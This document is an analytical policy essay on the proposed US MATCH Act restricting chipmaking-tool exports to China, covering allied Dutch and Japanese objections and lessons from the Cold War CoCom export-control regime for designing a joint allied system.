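Supporters soon looked for a larger bill to attach the measure to. Congress has passed the annual defence bill every year for more than half a century, so proposals attached to it are much more likely to pass than they would be alone. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the MATCH Act and two other export control bills to the defence bill, a step China criticised as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

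The defence bill itself was in trouble for unrelated reasons. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the House passed its version on 22 July by only 216 votes to 212. Most Democrats objected to the war in Iran, and a week earlier Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version over the war.

A scandal involving Nvidia gave the export control bills momentum in December. Senators questioned the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether it had knowingly helped to divert advanced chips to China. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved the three bills shortly before leading the hearing. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, his was the last approval they needed to go into the defence bill.

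On 9 December the MATCH Act was close to passage but not yet law, and the outcome still looked uncertain. The day before, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the act too broad and thought it might slip to 2027. On 9 December The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that all three bills were in the House's final version and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, was due in Washington on 9 and 10 December for what The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026) called a last-minute effort.

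### The case for a deadline

Supporters of the MATCH Act start with a difference between American and allied rules. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) argues that Dutch and Japanese companies can sell and service tools in China that American companies may not, even though the tools contain American technology. This is largely right about servicing and about sales to factories that officially make older chips, but it is less convincing as a description of the market as a whole. The Netherlands already requires licences for immersion machines, and American toolmakers such as Lam Research still do a lot of business in China.

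Supporters argue that the remaining sales matter. The Vandenberg Coalition says that China has imported hundreds of immersion machines from the Netherlands and that these need constant servicing from ASML. Tom's Hardware notes that SMIC makes its 7-nanometre chips with such machines and that no Chinese company is known to make a substitute in volume. If both points are correct, allied engineers are helping to keep China's most advanced production lines running. ASML points out that servicing gives it a view of these factories, but this does not make the machines less productive.

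The third premise is that quiet diplomacy has been too slow. The Dutch rule on immersion machines took effect almost eleven months after the first American controls, and the Dutch government took another year to cover the two older models. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, argue that Washington must rally its partners because the tools are critical to China's military ambitions. Supporters of the bill would add that Washington has been trying to rally them since 2018.

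Part of the delay came from legal procedure, though, and a threat would not have removed it. Japan's rule took effect about 175 days after the January 2023 understanding, and the Dutch rule after about 215. Neither country would have met a 150-day deadline without an extension, even though both had already agreed. They would also have had only 90 of those days to match the list of tools, because in the first two texts the list is not due until day 60. The 240 days in the rewrite are much more realistic.

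The last premise is that a deadline would end allied delay. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement from a Washington advocacy group, argues that the bill would close the allied gap because American controls would follow automatically if allies did nothing. An ally that stalls today keeps its sales, but under the bill it would lose both those sales and control over the licences. The Dutch decision of 2024 suggests that this can work, since the Dutch government matched an American restriction partly to regain its own authority.

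But a deadline also lets Chinese buyers know how long they have to stockpile. Under the rewrite, they would have up to 300 days if Washington granted the extension. The texts require officials to explain how they are preventing stockpiling during an extension, but set no such requirement for the first 240 days. ASML's order backlog would limit how many machines China could buy in that time, but spare parts would be easier to stockpile.

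The sponsors also have a commercial motive, which they state openly. The full title of Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* includes a promise of a level global playing field for American technology. The House rewrite forbids officials to use the extension in a way that would harm American companies' technological leadership relative to allied companies. Wanting competitors to follow the same rules is reasonable, and American companies would lobby harder against the controls if their competitors didn't have to follow them. But the commercial motive makes it harder to persuade a Dutch minister that the bill is only about security.

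### The Dutch and European objections

The main Dutch objection is about who decides on export controls. Quell reports that Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the restrictions went "far, far too far", and other Dutch politicians from different parties have defended the same principle. Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, also wants allies to agree on controls rather than have them imposed. France's trade minister has not ruled out EU countermeasures.

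The bill does start with negotiations and let allies keep their own licensing systems, as supporters can point out, but the Dutch would be negotiating over how to adopt a result that Congress had already chosen. The sponsors' description is milder than the text. Senate Democrats write that American controls would follow if allies "cannot demonstrate progress" by the deadline, but the text requires allies to have implemented the controls by then, and progress could only earn them an extension. The clause on monitoring allied licences also strengthens the Dutch objection, because matching the American controls would not fully restore Dutch authority.

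A second objection is that the bill covers too much. Sjoerdsma says it would restrict technology that cannot be used to make AI chips, and IO+ reports that Gallego, who expects Congress to keep restricting advanced technology, wanted it amended. The objection is strongest for immersion machines in factories that do make older chips for cars or appliances. Supporters reply that inspectors cannot easily verify what a factory makes, and that it can switch products after the machine arrives. A countrywide ban is simpler to enforce, but it also forbids some harmless sales, and the Netherlands would lose more from this than any other country.

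ASML's potential losses are less certain than the debate suggests. Sjoerdsma warned that the company might be unable to do business in China at all, Quell reports. It would then lose sales of about €9 billion a year at the 2026 level. Under the rewrite of 20 April, however, ASML could probably still sell dry DUV machines to Chinese factories that make older chips and do not belong to SMIC, CXMT or YMTC. It could also keep supplying foreign-owned plants in China. Sjoerdsma's warning better fits the first House bill, whose clause on partners might have reached much of the Chinese industry. Even under the narrower text, ASML's remaining business in China would be insecure, because the agencies could add more tools in their annual reviews.

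Dutch members of parliament also argue that Washington risks undermining the technological advantage it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Their argument is close to ASML's warning about faster Chinese self-reliance. The bill would partly address this concern by cutting off Chinese toolmakers as well as chipmakers. A company trying to copy ASML's machines would lose access to allied lasers, optics and other components. This might slow Chinese competitors even while the ban gave them more customers. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger, though Beijing was trying to replace foreign tools long before the bill.

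### Retaliation and American parts

The Dutch also have to consider Chinese retaliation, which Beijing threatened in April. Two Chinese regulations from that month would put ASML at risk whether it refused sales under Dutch law or under an American order. Matching American controls is probably safer, but the difference in risk may be small.

None of the three texts offers much help to an ally that loses its rare earths or its access to the Chinese market. The Senate bill describes "positive incentives" as part of the best and most sustainable route to agreement, and all three texts would have officials assess incentives, but none provides money or promises such an ally support. The bill therefore raises the penalty for leaving without offering definite compensation. Its supporters could add compensation without weakening the controls.

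Another worry is that allied companies will remove American parts from their machines. The bill gives them a reason to do so, because restricting the use of essential American components is one way it lets Washington control a Dutch machine. The rewrite directs officials to consider components such as deep ultraviolet light sources, lasers, optics and certain power generators. If ASML or Tokyo Electron found suppliers elsewhere, American component makers would lose business and Washington would lose some practical control over the machines.

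But removing the parts would not end the legal claim, because the bill also covers any foreign tool that contains a chip, on the same presumption as the existing foreign direct product rule. Companies with American customers, staff or subsidiaries also could not ignore a penalty from the Commerce Department. The danger is therefore that, over ten or fifteen years, allied companies might choose non-American suppliers whenever the quality was similar, and the United States would find it harder to stop a shipment if an allied government refused to help.

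### Japan and the other suppliers

The bill would also affect Japan's toolmakers. IO+ mentions Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron, and Nikon sells the kind of immersion machine that the bill would ban throughout China.

Japan's interests are more mixed than the Netherlands'. The MATCH Act would help create the broad coalition Japan wants, because it would also bind Dutch and South Korean competitors. But Japan is already under Chinese export restrictions and has asked the United States for help with them, so it has good reason to avoid a public quarrel with the Americans and to fear further Chinese punishment. Its silence on the bill would therefore be poor evidence of support.

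The bill may also apply to other governments. It defines an "allied supplier country" as any country, other than a country of concern, that produces a chokepoint tool, and it counts components as tools. Germany would seem to qualify because of Zeiss's optics, and South Korea because of its toolmakers. Under the House texts, officials could give the full certification only if all such countries had matched U.S. controls, so diplomats would have to negotiate with several governments at once.

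Washington has also asked for export control alignment through trade agreements, including one with Taiwan. Yee (2026), in *The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle*, asks what "alignment" in that agreement requires. The MATCH Act is harsher than an alignment clause, but it specifies more precisely what allies must do.

### Controls as bargaining chips

Washington has also given allies reason to distrust it by relaxing controls on its own companies' products while asking for stricter ones abroad. The best-known case is Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay within earlier American limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for it, which stopped sales to China. In July it reversed that decision, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to the talks over Chinese rare earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the American government 15 per cent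 of its revenue from these sales.

The revenue share particularly weakened the security argument, because a payment to the US Treasury does not make a chip any less dangerous in Chinese hands. The administration defended the sales by arguing that the H20 was much weaker than Nvidia's best chips and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That is a serious argument, but ASML makes much the same one about its older machines.

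The Trump administration then relaxed more controls, including by suspending the Affiliates Rule. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200, again for a share of the revenue. The resulting case-by-case policy was still in place a year later, according to Faisal. Congress had also tried to restrict chip sales through the Gain AI Act, a measure in the 2025 defence bill, but The Business Times reports that Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort, with White House support, to remove it. ASML has no comparable influence in Washington.

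Some Americans make the same complaint as the allies. When Trump met Xi in September 2026, Senate Democrats, including Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim, held a news conference to put pressure on Trump over his dealings with Xi (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). Schumer and Kim sponsor the MATCH Act and want stricter rules for both Nvidia and ASML. It would be unfair to accuse them of a double standard, but the allies have to deal with American policy as a whole.

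The relaxations also make it harder for allies to trust that Washington will keep its own controls. In the earlier invented example, an ally needed to be at least 83 per cent sure that its partners would stay. Each time Washington trades a control for minerals or money, Dutch and Japanese officials should be less sure that their partners will stay.

It can be sensible to control lithography machines more strictly than the chips they make, because the machines last longer. This weakens Sjoerdsma's complaint that the American position "doesn't add up", but it does not address the concern about reliability. Washington relaxed the chip rules during trade talks and has not explained them to its allies as part of a common plan.

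The MATCH Act would reduce this concern. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that it would write the existing tool controls into law, so that no president could remove them alone. An ally that matched the controls could then be more confident that the White House would not trade them away at the next summit, at least until the law expired. The accompanying AI Overwatch Act would do something similar for Blackwell-generation chips, which are newer than the H200, but those controls would be guaranteed for only 18 months. The H200 could apparently still go to China, and closing that gap would be a good start if Congress wanted to win over the Dutch.

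So far, the relaxations have given allied politicians an argument without visibly changing what their governments do. The Netherlands and Japan kept their controls through the H20 reversal, the truce and the H200 decision. No official in either country has publicly cited Washington's approval of Nvidia's sales as a reason for approving a particular sale. Case-by-case licensing could hide such a decision, so the lack of public evidence is only mildly reassuring. It is also hard to know how much the chip sales contribute to Dutch opposition to the bill, since The Hague would probably object to losing authority over ASML even if Nvidia sold nothing to China.

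### What a threat does to the next request

A threat can succeed today and still make an ally less likely to agree to the next request. Suppose Washington raises the penalty on the hypothetical ally in the earlier calculation from 2 to 3, and the ally resents this so much that it values the coalition at 2 instead of 3.

| | Before the threat | During the threat | After the threat ends |
|---|---|---|---|
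| Security benefit, as the ally sees it | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| American penalty | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| **Total for staying** | **5** | **5** | **4** |
| **Total for leaving** | **4.5** | **4.5** | **4.5** |
| Result | Stays by 0.5 | Stays by 0.5 | Leaves by 0.5 |

The damage becomes visible only when the law expires or a new administration stops enforcing it. The example assumes a lot of resentment, though. With a smaller drop, from 3 to 2.6, the ally would still stay once the threat ends.

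The Dutch record gives some evidence of the effect's size. Cooperation continued after the quarrel over the two older ASML models, and The Hague went on to control measuring and inspection systems as well. In 1982, by contrast, Washington tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline and gave up within months.

The MATCH Act could cause more resentment than the 2023 claim because it covers far more of ASML's business and the whole argument is public. In January 2023 the Dutch government could agree to a restriction without publishing a text or admitting that it had given way. IO+ reports that Sjoerdsma and Prime Minister Rob Jetten have since promised to do "everything in their power" to stop the bill, and they have appealed to Congress directly. Adopting its terms a few months later would embarrass them, even if they came to think some of the restrictions were sensible.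 A public ultimatum can therefore delay a concession that private talks might have produced.

The agencies would have to review the list of tools and factories every year, which could add items that the United States would ask allies to control. The texts set only one deadline for certification, so later additions would depend more on persuasion.

The United States needs some help from its allies that it cannot compel. It can forbid ASML to ship a machine and punish the company if it does, but it cannot easily make Dutch customs officers search for smuggled parts or Japanese officials share what they know about a Chinese buyer. It also cannot order one ally to help another when China retaliates. If the MATCH Act becomes law, it will probably stop more sales of immersion machines, because the penalty for ASML is so large. The harm is more likely to be to voluntary cooperation, because an annoyed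 government can do the minimum without breaking any rule.

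## Designing a joint control regime: CoCom and its proposed successors

Under the MATCH Act, Congress would set the rules and the allies would adopt them. Supplier countries could instead write the rules together, as the United States and its allies did during the Cold War in the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. The committee lasted from 1949 to 1994 despite several serious quarrels, so it is the best available evidence on how a joint regime can survive disputes. But it is only one case, and the Soviet Union was a very different target from China.

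### How CoCom worked

CoCom had no treaty. It remained a "gentlemen's agreement" because several governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), a study by two Dartmouth political scientists. The members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s, bringing the total to seventeen.

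Delegates met regularly in Paris, and the system worked roughly like this:

1. The delegates agreed on common lists of arms, nuclear items and dual-use goods such as computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools. Every member had to consent.
2. Each government put the lists into its own law and issued its own licences. The committee's decisions applied to all members at the same time.
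3. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc asked the committee for an exception. It had to show that the item no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to end up in military use.
4. If another member objected, the sale was not supposed to go ahead.

CoCom was informal, but compliance was not voluntary, because the Battle Act of 1951 allowed Washington to cut off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. Much of Western Europe depended on that aid at the time.

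### What strained it

CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when the list was fairly short and Washington often deferred to its partners. The list later grew, partly because civilian and military technology are hard to separate. In 1976 the Bucy Report, written for the Pentagon, argued that controls should cover manufacturing know-how as well as finished products. It also favoured controls on computers for commercial use, because widespread use would improve the Soviet Union's "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. The Pentagon then drew up a list of fifteen broad areas of technology and pressed the allies to follow it.

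American politics also made the list longer. Presidents Carter and Reagan used export restrictions to punish Moscow over the trial of a dissident, the invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland. Members of Congress publicised embarrassing sales, such as that of Western equipment to a Soviet plant whose trucks carried troops into Afghanistan. For officials, leaving a harmless item on the list was safer than removing it and perhaps having to explain the decision to Congress. In the 1980s the Pentagon still insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

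CoCom members asked for more and more exceptions, and by the détente of the 1970s there were thousands a year. Washington requested many itself, and the more it requested, the more its partners did too. The Nixon administration, for example, let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. Some members ignored the rules altogether.

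In the most famous violation, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines in the early 1980s. A Leningrad shipyard used them to make quieter submarine propellers, and American intelligence analysts found out only in 1987. Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests, but Lind and Mastanduno report that it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. France later defended its sales partly by saying that CoCom "did not work very well". Each seller could point to someone else's breach, so doubt about other members' restraint damaged the controls as much as greed did.

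The worst diplomatic quarrel was over a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, Washington imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union. In 1982 it extended them to European companies supplying the pipeline. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and a close ally of President Reagan, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." The French foreign minister spoke of economic warfare against allies. European governments told their companies to ignore Washington and deliver, and the sanctions did the Soviet Union little harm.

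The common list did not cover the pipeline equipment, so the Europeans were not breaking a promise. Washington had added a restriction of its own and tried to impose it on its allies. Moscow did not have to offer or threaten anything to cause this split. CoCom survived the quarrel, lasted another twelve years, and tightened its enforcement after the Toshiba sale.

### How much CoCom delayed the Soviet Union

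Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. The Pentagon later used documents from a Soviet informant, code-named Farewell, to calculate what the Soviet Union had gained from Western technology. It concluded that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The economist Philip Hanson, who wrote the standard study of Soviet technology imports, said only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development.

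These figures are hard to reconcile. Mountain's estimate of the Western lead in 1978 is less than half the Pentagon's estimate for a few years earlier, though he was writing about electronics more broadly. The Pentagon's figures also imply that Soviet engineers covered about sixteen years of Western progress in ten, which seems fast for an economy that struggled to use foreign technology. Both estimates came from people with a stake in the answer, since a large lead made the controls look useful and a shrinking one supported calls for more enforcement.

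The Soviet Union might also have fallen behind the West without export controls. Its factory managers risked missing their production quotas if they installed new equipment. The country also obtained a great deal of technology despite the embargo. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. Nobody can directly measure how much CoCom slowed Soviet progress, because there is no Cold War without it for comparison.

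Historians disagree about how well the Cold War controls worked. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", though it notes that officials at the time constantly complained that it didn't. Lind and Mastanduno think the controls plausibly helped, but that Soviet economic inefficiency mattered more. Their view seems better supported, and it is discouraging for controls on China, because Chinese companies are much better than Soviet ones were at absorbing and improving foreign technology.

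### The case against a formal successor

According to Lind and Mastanduno, one of the conditions that favoured CoCom still holds, because the United States and its allies still make most of the technology in question. Three others have become worse:

- **Threat.** The Soviet army stood in the middle of Germany, and crises over Berlin and Cuba kept the danger of war in view. The Netherlands and Germany face no direct military threat from China. South Korea and Taiwan do worry about China, but also about provoking it.
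- **Trade.** The Warsaw Pact accounted for at most 10 per cent of CoCom members' trade. China is a leading trade partner of every important supplier of chip technology and can retaliate by withholding minerals.
- **Institutions.** CoCom had regular meetings and common rules. Washington now negotiates with governments one by one, so their rules differ and take effect at different times.

They conclude that Washington should not try to build a new CoCom. A formal regime would force allies to choose publicly between the United States and China, and some, such as South Korea, might decline. Washington would then be tempted to punish those that declined with extraterritorial controls. It would also be tempted to use the regime for aims unrelated to military technology, which would weaken the consensus behind it.

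The premise about threat was stronger in 2025 than it is now. China's measures against Japan and European arms makers may have made allied governments warier since then, although a magnet shortage frightens people less than Soviet tanks did.

The trade figure shows how much China could damage an ally's economy, but not how much trade the ally would give up by joining. A regime that covered only advanced chipmaking machines would forbid a tiny share of Germany's exports. The comparison is therefore a good reason to prepare for retaliation, but a weaker reason to avoid a common list.

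The lack of an institution can be a problem without being worth fixing, if founding one would cause more trouble than it later prevented. But this argument applies mainly to a formal, public regime. CoCom was informal because its members did not want to be seen choosing sides, so its history gives little reason to reject a quiet committee.

### The case for a successor

Wolf and Weinstein (2022) made the opposite case in *COCOM's daughter?*, published three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Kevin Wolf had run export administration at the US Commerce Department, and Emily Weinstein was a researcher on Chinese technology policy. They proposed a new regime of "techno-democracies", meaning democracies that produce advanced technology. Their reasoning had four parts:

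1. Russia belongs to three of the four existing control regimes, which decide by consensus. It can block new controls and its own expulsion.
2. The existing regimes' mandates concern weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document even rules out measures directed against particular states.
3. The allies' response to the invasion proved that they could change their laws and control items outside the old lists.
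4. This cooperation would fade unless governments fixed it in laws and institutions.

They suggested that the allies start small, first putting their existing controls on Russia into a common document, then adopting a charter, and then agreeing on one new measure to show that the system worked. The most likely candidate was a common rule on unlisted goods for military users in countries under an arms embargo. Each member would need to hire more experts and have the legal power to control particular items, buyers and uses in particular countries. In return, trade in sensitive goods among members would become easier, and most American extraterritorial controls would no longer apply to their exports.

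The first two premises have held up well. The third shows that allies can change their laws quickly, but not that they would do so against China, and Wolf and Weinstein acknowledged that China would be harder. Wolf repeated the proposal to a Senate committee in February 2023, in testimony later published as *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*. SIPRI noted that proposals for alternative bodies had made little progress by June 2026.

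The fourth premise now looks too pessimistic, because the Netherlands, Japan and the EU all later adopted controls on chipmaking tools without a new regime. SIPRI points out that governments first discussed many of these controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Russia could block a formal decision there, but the other members could still compare drafts and adopt the controls nationally.

The proposed mandate is a larger problem. Besides military technology, it would cover supply chain security, human rights and China's pursuit of "strategic economic dominance". Wolf and Weinstein insist that the regime must not become a tool of protectionism, but admit that the line would be hard to draw. Beijing already tells Europeans that Washington uses security as a pretext for holding back Chinese industry. A mandate that mentioned economic dominance would make this argument much easier to believe.

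SIPRI itself advises strengthening the old regimes. It argues that their controls are more legitimate because they apply to every country and rest on shared reasons. It also argues that small steps towards including China might encourage it to moderate its own controls. This advice makes sense for nuclear and missile technology, where China also has an interest in preventing proliferation, but China is unlikely to agree to controls on the machines it most wants to buy.

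The two sides disagree less about chipmaking tools than their conclusions suggest. An informal committee of the few countries that make the tools, with a short control list and a purely military purpose, would avoid most of what Lind and Mastanduno fear. It would also provide the regular meetings and common rules that Wolf and Weinstein want. Whether it could withstand China's attempts to divide its members would depend on the details of its design.

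### Who can block a decision

Under a unanimity rule, a country trying to divide the group needs to win over only one member, which is easier when the group is large. Even if each of Wassenaar's 42 members had an independent 1 per cent chance of objecting to a new control, the chance that none objected would be about 66 per cent, compared with 97 per cent in a group of three.

But unanimity can also protect a coalition, depending on what happens when members fail to agree.

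| What requires everyone's consent | What one detached member can do alone |
|---|---|
| Adding an item to the list | Keep the item off |
| Removing an item | Nothing, because the item stays on |
| Granting an exception for a sale | Nothing, because the sale stays forbidden |
| Nothing, since each member decides on its own licences | Approve its own sales |

CoCom's rules on exceptions made it harder to divide the members than Wassenaar's do, at least on paper. If Moscow won over one member, that member still needed the others' permission to sell. Under Wassenaar, China would only need to persuade the Dutch government to get an immersion lithography machine. A regime meant to resist such pressure should make it easy to add items to the control list and hard to grant exceptions.

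Governments would dislike such a rule too, because it gives foreigners a say over their companies' sales. They might accept it more readily if only countries that make a tool, or an essential part of it, could vote on its export. The Netherlands and Japan would then decide on immersion lithography together with the United States and Germany, which supply important components. South Korea would have a vote on high-bandwidth memory, but not on lithography. China could not block a decision by winning over a country that had nothing to lose from it.

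Each member of a small group has more power and attracts more pressure. With chipmaking tools, that pressure is largely unavoidable because China already knows which countries make them. Countries without a vote could still help resist retaliation, so the voting members need not face it alone.

### Leading alone or acting together

The United States announced its October 2022 controls before any ally had agreed to match them. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, an early 2025 comparison of export control laws, gives an idea of the consequences. It cites a *Financial Times* analysis of Chinese customs data, which found that imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023. Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan, whose controls were about to take effect. Some of the increase might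 have happened anyway, because China was building many factories for older chips.

Simultaneous action would also make it harder for China to single out a country for retaliation. If three governments publish the same rule on the same day, Beijing has to punish all of them or explain why it is punishing only one. If they act months apart, it can punish each country that acts to deter the next.

But if the allies wait for everyone, controls can't begin until the slowest member agrees, and the longer the talks last, the more likely it is that someone leaks them to buyers. A member that China has won over can also delay the others without openly refusing. Leading alone also shows that the leader will accept losses itself, which was one of Washington's reasons for doing so in 2022.

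A sensible compromise would be to agree on a date in private and let each member stop licensing new orders as soon as the talks became public. If one government missed the date, the others could go ahead after a fixed period. Members would need emergency powers for this, and some would have to change their laws first.

### How long the list should be

CoCom's history suggests that a joint control list should be short. Each new item gives another industry a reason to complain and another ally a reason to hesitate. Licensing officials also have more applications to read, which leaves less time for the important ones. When an ally thinks an item is unnecessary, China can use that grievance to divide the allies.

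Very broad controls can also weaken the country that imposes them. The American share of the world satellite market fell from 63 per cent in 1998 to 41 per cent in 2005, after Washington tightened its export rules and foreign companies began designing American parts out of their products. Lind and Mastanduno attribute the fall to the controls, although stronger foreign competitors would probably have taken some of the market anyway.

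A list can also be too short, and the target country can work around one that never expands. SMIC's 7-nanometre chips show how much a list of only the newest machines would have missed. Some of the additions since 2022 closed real gaps, although Lind and Mastanduno are right that lists tend to grow for bad reasons.

The best safeguard might be an expiry date for each item. A machine could, for example, come off the list after three years unless the members renewed it. Officials who wanted to renew it would have to show that it still mattered and that China could not yet make an equivalent. Because renewal needs votes, a member that China had drawn away from the others would have a new chance to block the control. The members could prevent this by letting an item lapse only if a majority of the countries that make it agreed.

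### Whether to name China

Japan's rules do not mention China, and the Netherlands says its measures apply to all destinations. Neutral wording fits laws that grew out of the old regimes, and it lets ministers say their country is not joining a campaign against anyone. It also makes sending a machine to China through a third country harder, because exports to most of those countries need a licence too.

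Neutral wording has not done much to calm Beijing. China's diplomats complained about the Dutch and Japanese rules as if the rules had named China. Neutral wording may still help a government defend its decision at home to voters and to companies that trade with China.

The main drawback of a neutral rule is that it does not show how officials will treat a Chinese application, so China can encourage an ally to keep the rule but quietly change its licensing policy. Allies that prefer neutral wording would therefore do well to agree on a licensing policy in private and share the results with one another.

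Some controls, such as a list of forbidden buyers or a rule on factories that make advanced chips in China, cannot be neutral because they have to name their targets. Wolf and Weinstein wanted every member to have the power to write such controls, though members could have this power without using it often.

### Licensing and intelligence

The allies could share licensing decisions to different degrees. At the least, each government would tell the others which applications it refused. Under a stronger rule, which diplomats call "no undercut", if one member had refused a sale, another would have to consult it before approving a similar one. EU countries already do this among themselves. Under the strongest rule, no member could approve the sale of a listed machine to an advanced Chinese factory without the others' consent. CoCom required the same consent for exceptions to its embargo.

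Sharing refusals would help against backfill, but it wouldn't show when a member quietly relaxes its policy. To detect that, its partners would have to know about approvals too. If the Netherlands approved ten immersion machines for China in one quarter and thirty in the next, Japan and the United States should be able to ask why. The increase might have a good explanation, such as a new factory for car chips.

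Companies would object, with some reason, to giving this information to their rivals' governments. CoCom members complained that Washington held up their deals while approving similar American ones. A small secretariat could reduce the problem by collecting the figures and sharing them without prices or company names. It would still be easy to guess who had sold an immersion machine, since only two companies make them.

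Smaller allies also need help finding out who is behind an order. American officials cited by Lind and Mastanduno say Chinese and Russian buyers can set up a shell company in days, while exposing it can take years. Wolf and Weinstein wrote that the United States has more licensing, intelligence and enforcement staff per capita than its allies. It could therefore offer information that the others value, and a member that left the regime would lose access to it.

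SIPRI notes, however, that in March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced its officials' contact with foreign governments. If US and allied officials rarely meet, they will find it hard to trust one another with sensitive files.

### Exceptions and exit

A coalition without exceptions would probably not last. Washington let TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix keep equipping their Chinese factories, accepting weaker controls to keep South Korea's and Taiwan's support. Lind and Mastanduno see these waivers as a repeat of CoCom's loose enforcement, but the waivers also secured the cooperation of countries that the coalition needed.

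CoCom's experience suggests that the United States, as leader, has to follow the same rules as everyone else. Other members asked for more exceptions once the Americans did, and a French sale helped persuade Toshiba to sell to the Soviet Union. Under a new regime with the same rules for all, Washington would have needed to ask its partners before allowing Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips to go to China. No American president would be likely to agree to this. A weaker rule that required advance notice, a written reason and an expiry date for every exception might be more realistic. Washington could still decide for itself, but it could no longer surprise its allies with a deal at a summit.

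The members also need to know what happens if one of them wants to leave. CoCom had no treaty, so a government could have walked out at any time. A new agreement could ask for six months' notice, during which the departing member would keep its controls and the others would try to address its complaint. That would make a sudden bargain with Beijing harder, because the member could not lift its controls until the notice expired. But China could use the delay to increase the pressure, and other members might start to wonder whether they should leave too. A notice period still seems worth having, mainly because it gives partners time to make a better offer.

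### What the allies' laws allow

A joint regime can require only what its members' laws permit. The United States can restrict exports of listed items, exports to particular buyers or for particular uses, and services provided by its citizens. It can also apply many of these rules to foreign-made goods. The table shows what U.S. allies could do in early 2025, according to CSIS.

| | Control items outside the old regimes | List buyers | Restrict services for chipmaking |
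|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, Germany | Yes, through national lists | No, except through sanctions | No, only for weapons of mass destruction |
| Japan | Yes, under a 1949 trade law | Yes, but only for links to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses | No, only for weapons of mass destruction |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes, with narrower powers than the American list | Not under export control law, but a technology protection law can stop some transfers |
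| Taiwan | Yes | Yes, with narrower powers than the American list | Not under export control law, but other rules restrict work for China's chip industry |

At the time, no ally was known to have put China's main chip companies on a list of restricted buyers. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list in June 2025.

The Dutch government can require a licence for the spare parts and software updates that ASML sends to China, because those are items. It has a much weaker legal basis for restricting services, such as work in China by an ASML engineer who brings no controlled parts, software or technical data. The United States closed this gap in its own controls in October 2022 by deciding that helping to make advanced chips in China could support weapons of mass destruction. The allies have similar wording in their laws but interpret it more narrowly. A Dutch or Japanese government could in theory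 adopt the American interpretation, though its courts might not accept it.

Rules on unlisted goods have a similar limit. A notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) shows that Luxembourg and Hungary, for example, require a licence if an exporter merely suspects that an unlisted item is meant for certain weapons or military uses. An ordinary pump for a commercial chip factory would not normally need a licence under these rules, even if the factory made processors for AI.

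Allies also have no close equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, so their companies can sometimes avoid controls by moving production abroad. After Japan began requiring individual licences in 2019 to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, Japanese companies moved production to subsidiaries there, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites. This was legal, but it defeated much of the control's purpose.

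Gaps in legal authority explain only part of the difference between American and allied controls. Japan used a law from 1949 and the Netherlands used an existing EU provision, so both could have acted sooner. CSIS concludes that willingness and enforcement matter as well as legal authority. A government that wants to do less can still find it useful to lack legal powers, because telling Washington that its law does not allow a control gives less offense than refusing.

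### What the EU has changed

EU members can add national lists to the common one for reasons of public security. Since 2021 they have also been able to require a licence for items on another member's list. For instance, Belgian officials could use the Dutch list to stop the export of an etching machine from a warehouse in Belgium. The European Commission published a compilation of the national lists in July 2026 (Lester, 2026, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*). The Dutch list covers lithography, deposition, etching and measuring equipment, the Finnish list includes AI processors, and the Spanish list ranges from chipmaking tools to quantum computers.

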